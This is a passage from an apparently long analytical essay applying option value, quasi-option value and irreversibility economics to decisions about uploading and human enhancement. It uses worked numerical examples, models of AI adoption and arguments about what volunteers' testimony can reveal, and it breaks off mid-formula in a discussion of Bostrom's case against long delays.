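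People may also be wrong about *k*. Suppose engineers expect *k* to be 10, but there is a 20 per cent chance that reversal proves impossible when tried. In the bad case humanity loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 on average. This makes acting now worth 58.8, slightly less than waiting, even though reversal would probably work. *k* may also rise after the start, for instance if the transformation creates new people whom a reversal would harm, so the calculation should use the value of *k* at the time when people learn whether the transformation was good or bad.

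Both forms of protection depend on humanity finding out the truth. If it never does, waiting is worth 20 and acting now is worth 30, whatever *k* is, because humanity would never have a reason to reverse the change.

### Two other values with similar names

*Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (Weisbrod, 1964) started a different line of work, on option value. Someone who may want to visit a national park one day might pay to keep it open, even if they never go. Economists later defined option value as the most that such a person would pay in advance minus the average benefit they can expect from the park. If there is an even chance that they will want a visit worth £100 to them, the average benefit is £50. If they would pay at most £55 for a guaranteed right of entry, their option value is £5.

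Graham-Tomasi explains that Weisbrod's kind of option value comes from risk aversion, while Arrow and Fisher's exists even for a risk-neutral decision-maker who can learn. Weisbrod's can also be negative, depending on people's preferences. Someone might pay to keep hospitals for unaltered humans open, as insurance against later regretting their own enhancement. Part of that payment could be option value in Weisbrod's sense even if no new information about enhancement ever arrived. A risk-neutral person would not pay this premium, but would still put the quasi-option value in the example at 40.

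The other value comes from business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts from the observation that most investments are largely irreversible but can wait while the firm gathers information. Dixit and Pindyck developed the idea in a book of 1994, treating the chance to invest like a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something later but no duty to do so. In Traeger's notation, their value is

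max{*V*ˡ(1), *V*ˡ(0)} − max{*V*ⁿ(1), *V*ⁿ(0)}.

Option value is the most a decision-maker can get when it is possible to wait and learn, minus the most they can get when the choice is now or never. For the transformation, it is 60 − 30 = 30. Quasi-option value is larger, at 60 − 20 = 40, because it compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning, which is worth only 20. In practice, if humanity expected to learn nothing, it would act now and get 30.

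*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) uses Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200, and next year the price will move to either 100 or 300, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth 600. Waiting is worth 773, because the firm then builds only if the price rises. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the difference, 173, while the quasi-option value is 227.

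Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two values were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they generally are not, and Fisher conceded the point. The two values can lead to the same decision, but by different rules. If the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, it is better to wait. A positive quasi-option value does not by itself show this, because it can occur when immediate action is best and the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. For example, if the early benefit is raised to 50, the quasi-option value is 40 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.

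The terminology is still inconsistent. The OECD chapter acknowledges Traeger's distinction, but its formula for quasi-option value subtracts the value of immediate development or permanent preservation, whichever is greater, from the value of waiting. For the transformation, this formula gives 30, the Dixit–Pindyck figure. Checking what each author subtracted can explain why two sources report different "quasi-option values" for the same project.

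Quasi-option value is also distinct from the value of information, though the two can be confused, as Hanemann (1989) shows in *Information and the concept of option value*. In this example, the value of information in the whole decision is 30, because the news lets humanity get 60 instead of the 30 it would have got by acting now. Quasi-option value is the value of the news to someone who has already decided to wait. Hanemann adds that some of his conclusions change when people can choose any level of development instead of all or nothing, which matters for a transformation that could start with a small part of the population.

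### What the formula needs

To use the formula, somebody has to put every outcome on a single scale, which is hard even for forests. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about a forest's value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues, however, found a large effect when they surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The cost to respondents of committing at once, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75 per cent of the average amount they would pay.

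Fisher and Hanemann suggest asking a planner directly what information is worth. One could ask how much the planner would pay for it, or how much compensation they would want to go without it. The two answers are certain to agree only if money is a perfect substitute for what is at stake, and Fisher and Hanemann accept that it may not be. With human transformation, the early benefit of 10 might be lives saved, and the later loss of 100 might be the disappearance of human beings as we know them. Someone who thinks nothing could compensate for that loss can't put a number on it. Someone who can, but who values the lives saved at 50 instead of 10, should go ahead at once.

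It is also unclear whose scale to use. People who have been through the transformation might score the result at +100, while their unaltered grandparents would have scored the same world at −100.

The formula can be useful even without a precise probability. The 0.6 in the example isn't based on any experiment or past record, and for human transformation there may never be one. But with these payoffs and full learning, waiting is better for any chance of success below 90 per cent, so it is enough to know that the chance is between 20 and 80 per cent. The OECD chapter adds that waiting may also improve our knowledge of the probabilities. If people can't give even a rough range, though, they can't use the formula.

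The formula also requires a single decision-maker, which humanity lacks. Any one of many governments and companies might go ahead while the others wait. The 2015 finance paper cites work by Fuji and Ishikawa, who found theoretical difficulties with quasi-option value when decision-makers compete.

Suppose two countries can each transform all of humanity, and only a country that acts now gets an early benefit of 10. If both wait, each can expect 60. If one acts, the other misses the early benefit and is left with the later gamble, which is worth 20. A country that is sure its rival will act therefore does better to act too, and get 30. Each should wait as long as it thinks the chance of being pre-empted is below 75 per cent. Above that, both may rush into a transformation they would rather have postponed, even though each has calculated correctly.

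## Whether waiting teaches what we need to know

In the worked example, where the transformation turns out to be worth either 100 or −100, waiting is worth 60 only because humanity learns which by the second period. Botanists can study a wild plant without disturbing its habitat, but nobody can study a society of uploads before one exists. If humanity learns nothing by waiting, then waiting is worth only 20, less than the 30 it would get by acting at once. So premise (3), that waiting brings information that bears on whether to go ahead, needs its own defence.

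The information doesn't have to be certain to arrive. Suppose that waiting settles the question with probability *q* and otherwise leaves everyone as ignorant as before. Waiting is then worth

60*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 40*q*,

which is more than 30 whenever *q* is above 0.25. Someone who sees one chance in three that a generation of research would settle the matter should still prefer to wait. But the research has to succeed without anybody having been transformed, and for some questions the chance of that may be close to zero.

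### When only acting reveals the answer

Two 1984 papers, Miller and Lad's *Flexibility, Learning, and Irreversibility in Environmental Decisions* and Freeman's *The Quasi-Option Value of Irreversible Development*, consider a planner who can learn the effects of development only by developing. According to Attanasi and Montesano's *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (2010), both conclude that such a planner should develop at least a small part of the land straight away. Postponing all development in order to learn its effects would be self-defeating, because the planner can't learn them while waiting.

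Fisher and Hanemann accepted this in their 1985 note but doubted that it applied often. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether oil lies off the Californian coast. In most conservation decisions, they thought, the main doubt is about the value of what development would destroy, and biologists can investigate the medicinal uses of plants without clearing any land. Human transformation involves both kinds of doubt. We could learn much more about what is valuable in present human life without altering anyone, but many worries about uploading or merger concern the new state, and investigating those is probably more like drilling for oil.

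Freeman assumed that any development at all, however little, reveals everything. The planner should then develop either the whole tract or the smallest amount possible. In the example, say that a pilot transforms 1 per cent of humanity and settles the question. It brings an early benefit of 0.1. If the news is good, everyone else follows, which is worth 60 on average, and if the news is bad, the 1 per cent are stuck with a loss of 1, which happens with probability 0.4. The total is

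0.1 + 60 − 0.4 = 59.7.

That is nearly twice the 30 from transforming everyone now, and only 0.3 less than waiting would be worth if the answer came for free. So learning by doing can refute the case for pure delay and leave the case for caution almost intact, since 99 per cent of people still wait for the result. (The average also hides something. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and there is a 40 per cent chance that they end up permanently in a bad state for everyone else's benefit.)

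Whether waiting teaches us what we need to know depends on how much we learn from a given amount of development, which Fisher and Hanemann call the "information production function". Attanasi and Montesano think the chance of learning should normally rise with the amount of development. A company that drills deeper is more likely to discover whether there is oil, and someone who fells only a few trees learns very little about whether a species will die out.

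Suppose, then, that transforming a share *s* of humanity reveals the truth with probability *s*. The value of doing so is

20 + 10*s* + 40*s*(1 − *s*).

The last term multiplies the share of people whose transformation produces the news by the share who can still act on it. A 1 per cent pilot is now worth about 20.5, much less than acting at once. The best share is 62.5 per cent, which is worth 35.6 but is too large to reasonably call a pilot. Whether small trials are nearly perfect or nearly useless therefore depends on one assumption about how information arrives, and nobody has measured how it arrives for any route to a posthuman future.

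Attanasi and Montesano define *testing value* as the gain from being able to learn by acting, beyond what waiting would reveal. In the last example it is 5.6, the difference between 35.6 with such learning and 30 without it. They find that testing value can lead a planner to preserve more rather than develop more, as it does here. Humanity would transform everybody at once if it could not learn from a partial transformation, but because it can, 37.5 per cent stay as they are until the result is known.

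They also report, to their surprise, that testing value at first rises with the chance of learning by waiting. If waiting has an independent 25 per cent chance of revealing the truth, the best share in the example falls to 50 per cent and testing value rises to 7.5. Outside research makes it more worthwhile to hold people back, so partial transformation becomes more attractive relative to complete transformation. Above 25 per cent, testing value falls because waiting without testing has become a better alternative than acting at once. Laboratory research and human trials can therefore support each other up to a point.

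### Two models of AI adoption

Economists studying how fast an economy should adopt AI have made opposite assumptions about learning. The two models below cover sectors that switch from an old technology to a new one, not the replacement or alteration of human beings. Their results in years or probabilities don't carry over to succession, although their reasoning about information might.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume learning by waiting. The new technology makes output grow faster, but it may have a hidden flaw that leads to a "disaster", their word for the discovery that it has many harmful uses. When a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back. If μ is society's current probability that a disaster will happen at all, and λ is the rate at which one would arrive if it were coming, then for as long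 as none has happened

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each year without a disaster makes one seem a little less likely, so a planner can let more sectors adopt the technology, starting with those that would do the least damage.

In their illustration, they set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology when the disaster strikes cannot switch back, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows at 3.8 per cent, almost 60.

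In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology takes longer to adopt fully because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when misused. And when the benefits grow quickly, most of them lie in the distant future, so a short delay at the start loses relatively little. Adoption of the faster technology still starts sooner, even though it finishes later. With these numbers, their formula has the first sectors switching after about nine years under fast growth and 18 under slow growth.

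The planner in this model learns at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. The planner's belief that a disaster will occur falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40, even if nobody has used the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They add that early adoption might help society to learn or might increase the risk, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

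The assumption may be tolerable for AI software, but it would be a serious mistake for uploading. If nobody uploads for forty years, there will be no uploading disasters in that time, however dangerous uploading is, so their absence would not be evidence that uploading is safe.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes learning by doing in a model with two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if AI is harmful, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ and adopts an amount *x* between 0 and 1. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this before the second period with probability *x*. The second period counts for δ times as much as the first.

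Take a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and a δ of 0.9. A planner who could never learn anything would adopt if the average benefit were positive, which means for any μ below one third. Now let the planner learn, and suppose that adoption is reversible. Adopting fully for one period, then continuing only if no harm appears, is worth

*b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*.

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints *d* − δ*b* in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 0.90, but the draft's own expression for welfare implies a plus sign.) So if the planner can undo the adoption, it makes sense to accept an expected loss in the first period for what adoption will reveal.

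If adoption is irreversible, whatever the planner adopts in the first period stays in the second. As long as the planner would go on to adopt fully after hearing no bad news, the value is

(*x* + δ)(*b* − μ*d*) + δμ(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The product *x*(1 − *x*) appears again, for the same reason as before. Full adoption is best only if the planner would gain nothing by holding back the last unit. This requires μ to be at most *b*/((1 + δ)*d* − δ*b*), which is 1/4.8, or about 0.21. If μ is between 0.21 and about 0.37, the best plan is to adopt partially and watch, and if it is higher, it is better not to start. At a μ of 0.3, for instance, the planner should adopt about 59 per cent.

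Irreversibility therefore has two effects in Gans's model. An optimistic planner, with μ between 0.21 and 0.33, should delay some adoption. A slightly pessimistic one, with μ between 0.33 and 0.37, should adopt something that would seem not worth adopting if there were nothing to learn. In the version published in 2025, Gans keeps the general conclusion that learning by doing tends to favour faster adoption, and more strongly if adoption may be reversible.

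Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning", and he doubts that a laboratory could reveal the most important harms of AI, such as misinformation or the loss of jobs. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal Economic Policy, concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if it teaches people something about the harms. A critic could reasonably ask anyone who proposes a moratorium on uploading or germline enhancement what researchers would study during it. Acemoglu and Lensman could answer that question for some misuses of AI. Gans would have a similar question for a government that said it was adopting a technology quickly in order to learn about it but set up no way to monitor the results.

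### Trials that also need time

Some policies fall between pure delay and immediate adoption. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule. A regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a "sandbox", a restricted trial, and then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The staged plan for uploading, in which a thousand volunteers go first and an assembly then votes, has much the same form.

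But a year may be too short for such a trial. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning by making knowledge depend on how far the technology has spread and how much time has passed. The model allows for side effects that become visible only when there has been enough of both. If uploaded minds slowly became unstable in their third decade, thirty years of research on brain scans and a one-year trial of a thousand uploads might not reveal it.

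Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator overseeing a firm that stands to gain more than society does, or to lose less. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns, and adoption of the technology can never decrease. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may have spread by each date, which the regulator adjusts as news comes in. The firm may stay below the cap if it learns something worrying. The cap combines a slower rate with a series of checkpoints, because the regulator decides at every date whether to raise it.

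The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. It also assumes that the technology is either good or bad, and that society and the firm agree on which, differing only in how much each outcome matters to them. This doesn't describe people who disagree about whether a posthuman world would be good at all.

### What unaltered people cannot know

Even a perfect research programme might not teach us everything we need to know. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the usual method of imagining the outcomes and picking the best does not work for some choices. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) explains two ways this can happen. A choice is *epistemically* transformative if only those who have had the experience can have the relevant knowledge. It is *personally* transformative if the experience may change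 the person's preferences, values and identity. Having a first child could well be both.

Becoming posthuman would be both to an extreme degree. If the only way to know what it is like to have ten times the memory and three new senses is to have them, then waiting will not give that knowledge to people who lack them. Paul's argument is therefore a more serious problem for premise (3) than an ordinary gap in the evidence would be. More time and money can raise *q* if researchers only lack good equipment, but not if the obstacle is that they are human.

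But Paul's argument doesn't support going ahead quickly. If everybody became posthuman at once, everybody would learn what it was like, but nobody would still have a decision to make with that knowledge. In the formula, *s* would be 1, so *s*(1 − *s*) would be zero. The knowledge would be useful only if some people acquired it first and could pass it on to the rest.

We also don't always need to know what an experience is like to judge it. Couples who have never been parents can find out what a child costs and how often babies wake at night, and decide partly on that basis. If uploads fell silent after six months, we could reject uploading without knowing how it had felt. The option argument needs only information that might change the decision, and we can get much of that without having the experience ourselves.

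But some people want enhancement mainly for experiences they can't yet imagine, and for them the missing knowledge is central. Ji mentions Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person works towards a value they don't yet fully understand, like someone who keeps going to concerts in the hope of learning to love opera. This suggests that we could learn about posthuman life in small steps. A person with one modest enhancement would still share most of our concerns and could describe a small difference to us. But what we learn at each step applies mostly to the next one. A person with a slightly better memory may know no more than we do about having a thousand times as much memory.

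### Volunteers as witnesses

The obvious reply to Paul is that volunteers could go first and report back. Medicine routinely relies on such reports. Someone who has never had malaria can trust people who have had it when they say it is dreadful. Their reports are good evidence because they were much like us before the illness and in most respects still are.

A transformation could weaken this evidence in several ways. People who volunteer for the first uploads will probably be unusually keen on uploading, so their contentment may not predict anyone else's. Because the step is irreversible, they will also have a motive to believe they chose well. They might fear that someone would switch them off if they reported being unhappy.

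A harder problem is that the change may alter the standards by which the volunteers judge it. Suppose an enhancement removes both the capacity for grief and any wish to have it back. The volunteers truthfully report that they are very satisfied and miss nothing. Someone who thinks grief is part of loving people will conclude that the enhancement took away something valuable along with the ability to notice its absence. The volunteers will reply that their critic is attached to an old form of suffering. Both sides already know how the volunteers feel, so more such reports won't settle the disagreement.

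Uploads' own reports could be worthless as evidence of whether they have experiences at all. A perfect copy of a talkative person's mind will say that it is conscious and enjoying itself whether or not it is conscious, so we can't learn which is true from what it says.

Suppose the volunteers in the worked example give unreliable reports, praising the transformation 95 per cent of the time if it is good and 80 per cent of the time if it is bad. A favourable report would raise the probability that it is good only from 60 to 64 per cent. A 1 per cent pilot that provided no evidence beyond the volunteers' report would be worth about 25, compared with 59.7 for one that settled the question, and humanity would do better to act at once. An unfavourable report, however, would reduce the probability to 27 per cent. Complaints are much stronger evidence than praise here because the volunteers wanted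 the change and their new values should dispose them towards it.

Researchers could improve on simple testimony by asking volunteers, before the change, to write down what they would regard as a failure, such as losing interest in their children. Outsiders could later check whether it had happened. A reversible trial would be better still, because people who had returned could compare the two states, as far as an unaltered brain can remember the altered one. If most of those offered a free return took it, that would be strong evidence against the change, but few taking it would be weaker evidence in its favor, for the reason the grief example gives.

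Volunteers might be fairly reliable about their health, abilities and behaviour, and about whether they are miserable. They are much less reliable about whether their new life is better than the old one by standards that the rest of us have reason to accept. Most readers will still want to hear from them, and they should, provided that nobody treats the volunteers' happiness as proof that the new life is better.

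### From a thousand people to a species

A trial may show what happens to each volunteer but not what happens when everyone does the same. Gans makes a version of this point about AI, arguing that a laboratory can identify a technology's direct effects but not its "equilibrium" effects, which appear once people have adjusted to it and to one another. For example, a new social media algorithm may look innocuous at first and change behaviour more broadly after its release.

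The first thousand uploads would live in a world run by billions of biological humans, who would maintain the power stations and enforce the law. Employers might pay these uploads very well because they would be rare and could work quickly. A billion uploads could compete with one another until their wages barely covered their electricity, and they might have the power to change the rules the rest of us live under, which the first thousand would lack. These differences don't come from anything inside an individual upload, so even the most careful study of the first thousand couldn't reveal them.

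Heritable enhancement also has biological effects that a small trial could miss. An edit that protects each carrier from one disease might leave a whole population vulnerable to another if nearly everybody carried it, but trial participants would be surrounded by people with other variants. Effects on grandchildren take two generations, or about 50 years, to appear, and recruiting more volunteers would not shorten the wait.

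A trial with a whole community would teach us more than one with scattered individuals. An island of 20,000 enhanced people could show how they bring up children, divide property and govern themselves. But the island would still have unaltered neighbours to trade with and to call on in an emergency, so neither it nor any other small-scale trial could show what happens when nobody unaltered remains.

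How large a pilot must be to be useful, the question disputed earlier, depends on what we want to learn. For facts about individuals, Freeman's extreme assumption is close to right, and a pilot of a few thousand people might settle most of what there is to know. What we learn about societies may grow roughly in proportion to the share of people transformed, in which case most of humanity would already have changed by the time we had the information. We would learn what a world with no unaltered humans is like too late to use the knowledge.

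### Which questions time can answer

Sorted by what it would take to answer them, the main uncertainties about human transformation look something like this.

| Question | What might answer it | Would delay alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a brain scan capture everything that memory depends on? | Work on animals and donated brains | Yes |
| What does a gene variant do over a lifetime? | Long studies of people who carry it naturally | Yes, if such people exist |
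| Could engineers make the change reversible? | Laboratory work, then trials | Partly |
| Do altered people stay well for decades? | A small trial and decades of observation | Only once the trial has begun |
| How would an economy or a government work if most people were altered? | Change on a large scale | Very little |
| Are uploads conscious? | A well-supported theory of consciousness | Perhaps |
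| What is it like to be posthuman? | Becoming posthuman | No |
| Would a happy posthuman world be a good replacement for ours? | Moral reflection | Perhaps |

The two entries marked "perhaps" for reasons other than a lack of trials are the hardest to classify. Scientists could make great progress on consciousness without uploading anyone, but they would have tested their theory only on brains, and critics could always say that it might fail for software. Moral reflection needs no volunteers either, but philosophers may still be divided along the same lines after another century of work.

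Someone might object that the questions in the lower half of the table are the ones that matter most, and that a delay which can't answer them is pointless. The worked example shows why this doesn't follow. Keep the overall chance of a good outcome at 0.6, but let it depend on two questions. Researchers can answer the first by waiting, and nobody can ever answer the second. If *p* is the chance that the first answer is favourable, the chance that the second is favourable too has to be 0.6/*p*. Humanity waits, and goes ahead only if the first answer is favourable. This policy is worth

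100 × [0.6 − (*p* − 0.6)] = 100 × (1.2 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.75, waiting is worth 45, compared with 30 for acting now, even though humanity still goes ahead with the same 20 per cent chance of disaster. If *p* is 0.95, waiting is worth only 25, because the research would almost certainly bring good news and leave the main risk unchanged. The two policies are equal when *p* is 0.9, so with these payoffs delay is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the answers researchers can find will be bad news.

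The option argument is therefore useful to people who oppose a fast transition because they fear technical failure. It is much less useful to those who are confident that the technology would work but object that nobody can know whether posthuman life is worth having, because a hundred years of research would not reduce their doubt. They may have other reasons to refuse, but they can't justify waiting as a way to find out.

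## When irreversibility does not favour waiting

Premise (5) is that we lose less by waiting than the option is worth. In the worked example, waiting gave up only an early benefit of 10, so the premise was easy to satisfy. Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved, for the cases they studied, that we should do less of a change now if we can't undo it and will know more about it later. This *irreversibility effect* does not hold in general.

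### The conditions it needs

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, considered someone who makes a first choice, receives some news, makes a second choice and only then finds out the truth. He asked how the first choice should change if the person expects better news. He counted news as better if it would leave every user at least as well off, whatever their goals and options.

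The irreversibility effect holds if the first choice is all or nothing and nobody can undo it. A person who has already acted can't use later information, so better information can only make waiting more attractive. The worked example has this form, which is why learning favoured delay so clearly there.

Whether more informative news favours doing less at the start is harder to determine when people choose an amount, such as how much farmland to pave or how strong an enhancement to adopt. It depends on how the later benefit of having done a little more at the start varies with what people come to believe. More informative news more often leaves people nearly certain one way or the other. If the extra benefit curves downwards when plotted against beliefs, these more extreme beliefs lower its average, by Jensen's inequality, and people should do less at the start. If it curves upwards, they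 should do more. Epstein proved that if it does neither throughout, the effect can go either way, depending on which two sources of news we compare.

A planner who can pave farmland but never restore it should pave less now if she expects better information later, at least when total welfare is the sum of welfare in the two periods. Spending is irreversible too, since money spent this year can't be invested next year, but expecting better information doesn't always favour saving. Someone who expects to learn more about investments has a reason to save more, so that she can use what she learns. But she can also expect to do better with whatever she saves, so she can afford to spend more now. In Epstein's model, the outcome depends on her *relative risk aversion*, a measure of how much she dislikes gambling with a given share of her wealth. At a value of 1, she doesn't mind an even chance of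 doubling or halving her wealth. Below 1, the prospect of better information makes her save more, and above 1 it makes her spend more.

Epstein's all-or-nothing result also requires that reversal be impossible. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, showed that if people can restore a developed resource at a fixed cost per unit, the prospect of more information can lead them to develop either more or less of it. The same thing can happen in the worked example. Let the chance of a good outcome be 30 per cent instead of 60, and let reversal cost 12. If no news is coming, the best that people who act now can do is take the early 10 and then pay 12 to go back, since keeping the change would lose 40 on average. That is worth −2, so humanity should stay as it is. But if the truth will come out in the second period, acting now is worth

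10 + 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 12 = 31.6,

while waiting is worth 30. The prospect of learning has made it better to act, because people who act now will pay for a reversal only if they turn out to need one.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect nevertheless holds more widely than economists generally recognise. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* makes the same case and adds that the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. This condition fails in the example with cheap reversal, where the news is worth 33.6 to people who have acted and 30 to people who have waited. The effect also fails if people are very unwilling to accept less at one time in return for more at another.

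One of Mäler's results is more favourable to caution. He finds that people who don't know whether a change is reversible should do less of it than if they were sure they could undo it, though more than if they were sure they couldn't. The best amount falls as irreversibility becomes more likely, even if they expect to learn nothing. So doubt about whether we could return from uploading is a reason to upload fewer people, whatever research is under way.

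### Attitudes to risk

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied harms that build up with exposure, like those from asbestos or greenhouse gases. An enhancement drug might cause this kind of harm by leaving a residue in the brain. Researchers may find out next year whether the residue is harmful, but people have to choose this year's dose now. Should they take less than they would if nobody were doing the research?

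The research gives them one reason to take a larger dose now and another to take a smaller one. They can adjust next year's dose to the facts, so they can expect to do better overall and worry less about the future, which favours a larger dose now. But their future also becomes more variable, because good news might lead them to take a lot and bad news might force them to cut back sharply. A careful person may want to prepare for that by taking less now.

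Gollier and colleagues found that the second reason wins only if a person's *prudence* is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly someone wants to save more when their future income becomes riskier. If someone has constant relative risk aversion γ and consumes an amount *c*, their absolute risk aversion is γ/*c* and their prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition is then

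γ + 1 > 2γ,

which means that γ has to be below 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence hardly settles the matter. For preferences outside a special mathematical family, they prove that examples exist in both directions. The condition still works if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes.

In their simulation with a γ of 0.5, the best initial consumption of a possibly toxic good falls from 10 to 4 as the expected information improves from none to the highest level they tried. If people also can't remove the accumulated substance faster than it decays, the best initial consumption falls to less than 2, so irreversibility strengthens the case for restraint when γ is 0.5. With a γ of 2, irreversibility and the attitude to risk have opposite effects, and better information sometimes raises the best initial consumption.

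Very risk-averse people might still take very small doses whether or not research is coming, but they can't always cite the research as a reason to take even less. So someone who says "we should enhance ourselves only slightly for now, because we'll soon know more" is relying on an assumption about attitudes to risk that isn't needed to oppose a single irreversible transformation of everybody.

### When caution is irreversible too

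Climate economists found that protective measures can also be hard to undo. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a government can spend 40 now to prevent all climate damage. Without the spending, there is an even chance of damage severe enough to justify it and an even chance of no damage. If the government waits ten years, it will know which case it faces, and will spend the 40 only if it has to. But in the severe case, emissions will by then have caused lasting damage of *D*. Acting now costs 40, while waiting costs ½(40 + *D*) on average, so waiting is cheaper if *D* is less than 40.

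The government can't recover money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, which favours delay, but it also can't undo the damage *D*, which favours early action. Knowing that a decision has irreversible consequences doesn't tell us which effect is larger.

Gollier and colleagues quote Kolstad's 1996 observation that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low can't instantly get rid of the equipment. Kolstad found that precautionary cuts were not the best policy in a model where society can never relax its controls on emissions. Pindyck treated emission cuts like an irreversible business investment, which made greater uncertainty about the future cost of pollution a reason to postpone them. Ulph and Ulph, in *Global Warming, Irreversibility And Learning*, adapted an empirical model of global warming and found that, for most parameter values,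 a government that expects better information about the damage should cut emissions less now than one that does not. These results compare the right amount of action when governments expect to learn more with the right amount when they don't, so they don't show that governments should do nothing about the climate.

In some of these models, lasting damage also gives little reason to wait, because it matters only if people later want to go back further than they can. Gollier and colleagues think it rather unlikely that we will ever want negative emissions. Human transformation may be quite different. In the worked example, there is a 40 per cent chance that humanity would want to return to its old state, so being unable to do so is a serious loss.

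But restraint about human transformation can also involve sunk investment. A worldwide ban on uploading would need inspectors, courts and treaties, and laboratories would close while their staff retired or found other work. If people later decided that uploading was a good idea, they couldn't quickly rebuild the laboratories or replace the staff, and the enforcement agencies might resist being abolished. In that case the ban would have closed off uploading, even though its supporters had only meant to preserve future choices.

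### Options that close during the wait

Humanity can also lose the chance of a good transformation even if nobody bans it. An engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation first, or a long economic collapse could leave nobody able to build the technology. A less careful country or company might transform everyone while the rest of the world was still deciding.

Return to the original example, in which acting now is worth 30 and waiting with full learning is worth 60. If the opportunity disappears during the wait with probability *h*, leaving everyone as they are, waiting is worth only

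60(1 − *h*),

and acting now is better once *h* exceeds 0.5. For a wait of fifty years, that is a risk of about 1.4 per cent a year, and for a wait of ten years it is about 6.7 per cent a year. If the research has only an even chance of settling the question, waiting is worth 40 before we allow for *h*, and the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The limit also depends on what happens when the opportunity closes. If its closing leaves humanity in a state worth *B*, waiting is worth 60(1 − *h*) + *hB*.

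| What happens during the wait | Value of *B* | Waiting loses once *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A rival takes the same gamble without learning more | 20 | 75% |
| Humanity loses the capacity and stays as it is | 0 | 50% |
| A careless rival goes ahead with a 30% chance of success | −40 | 30% |
| A catastrophe is as bad as a failed transformation | −100 | 19% |

So even if waiting is worth twice as much as acting when nothing goes wrong, a one-in-five chance of catastrophe could reverse the comparison. However, these figures assume that acting now would prevent the catastrophe. An asteroid might destroy the computers that run uploaded minds as easily as it would kill people with bodies. If the catastrophe would reduce the later value to zero whether or not humanity had transformed itself, acting now is worth 10 + 20(1 − *h*), and waiting remains better until *h* passes 0.75. Danger is a reason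 to hurry only if the transformation would make us safer or has to happen before the danger arrives.

The argument about rivals has the same limitation. A country doesn't stop another country from uploading everyone just by enhancing its own citizens, although it might gain the power to stop it. Still, competition can make countries rush even when each would rather wait. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when the problem is global pollution.

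### A patient who may need surgery

In his working paper on superintelligence, Bostrom argues in detail against long waits. His numbers don't apply to uploading or enhancement, but people deciding about those would face a similar choice between a risky change and a status quo with its own dangers.

Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* stance, which here means that he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity considering superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play is safe. The patient might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but the disease will continue in the meantime. In his model, the main harm from delay is that people die before they can benefit from superintelligence.

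Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death now, which he sets at 1/40, and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400. Safety research reduces the chance that the launch kills everybody at a continuous rate *r*. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch once the remaining risk is no higher than

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

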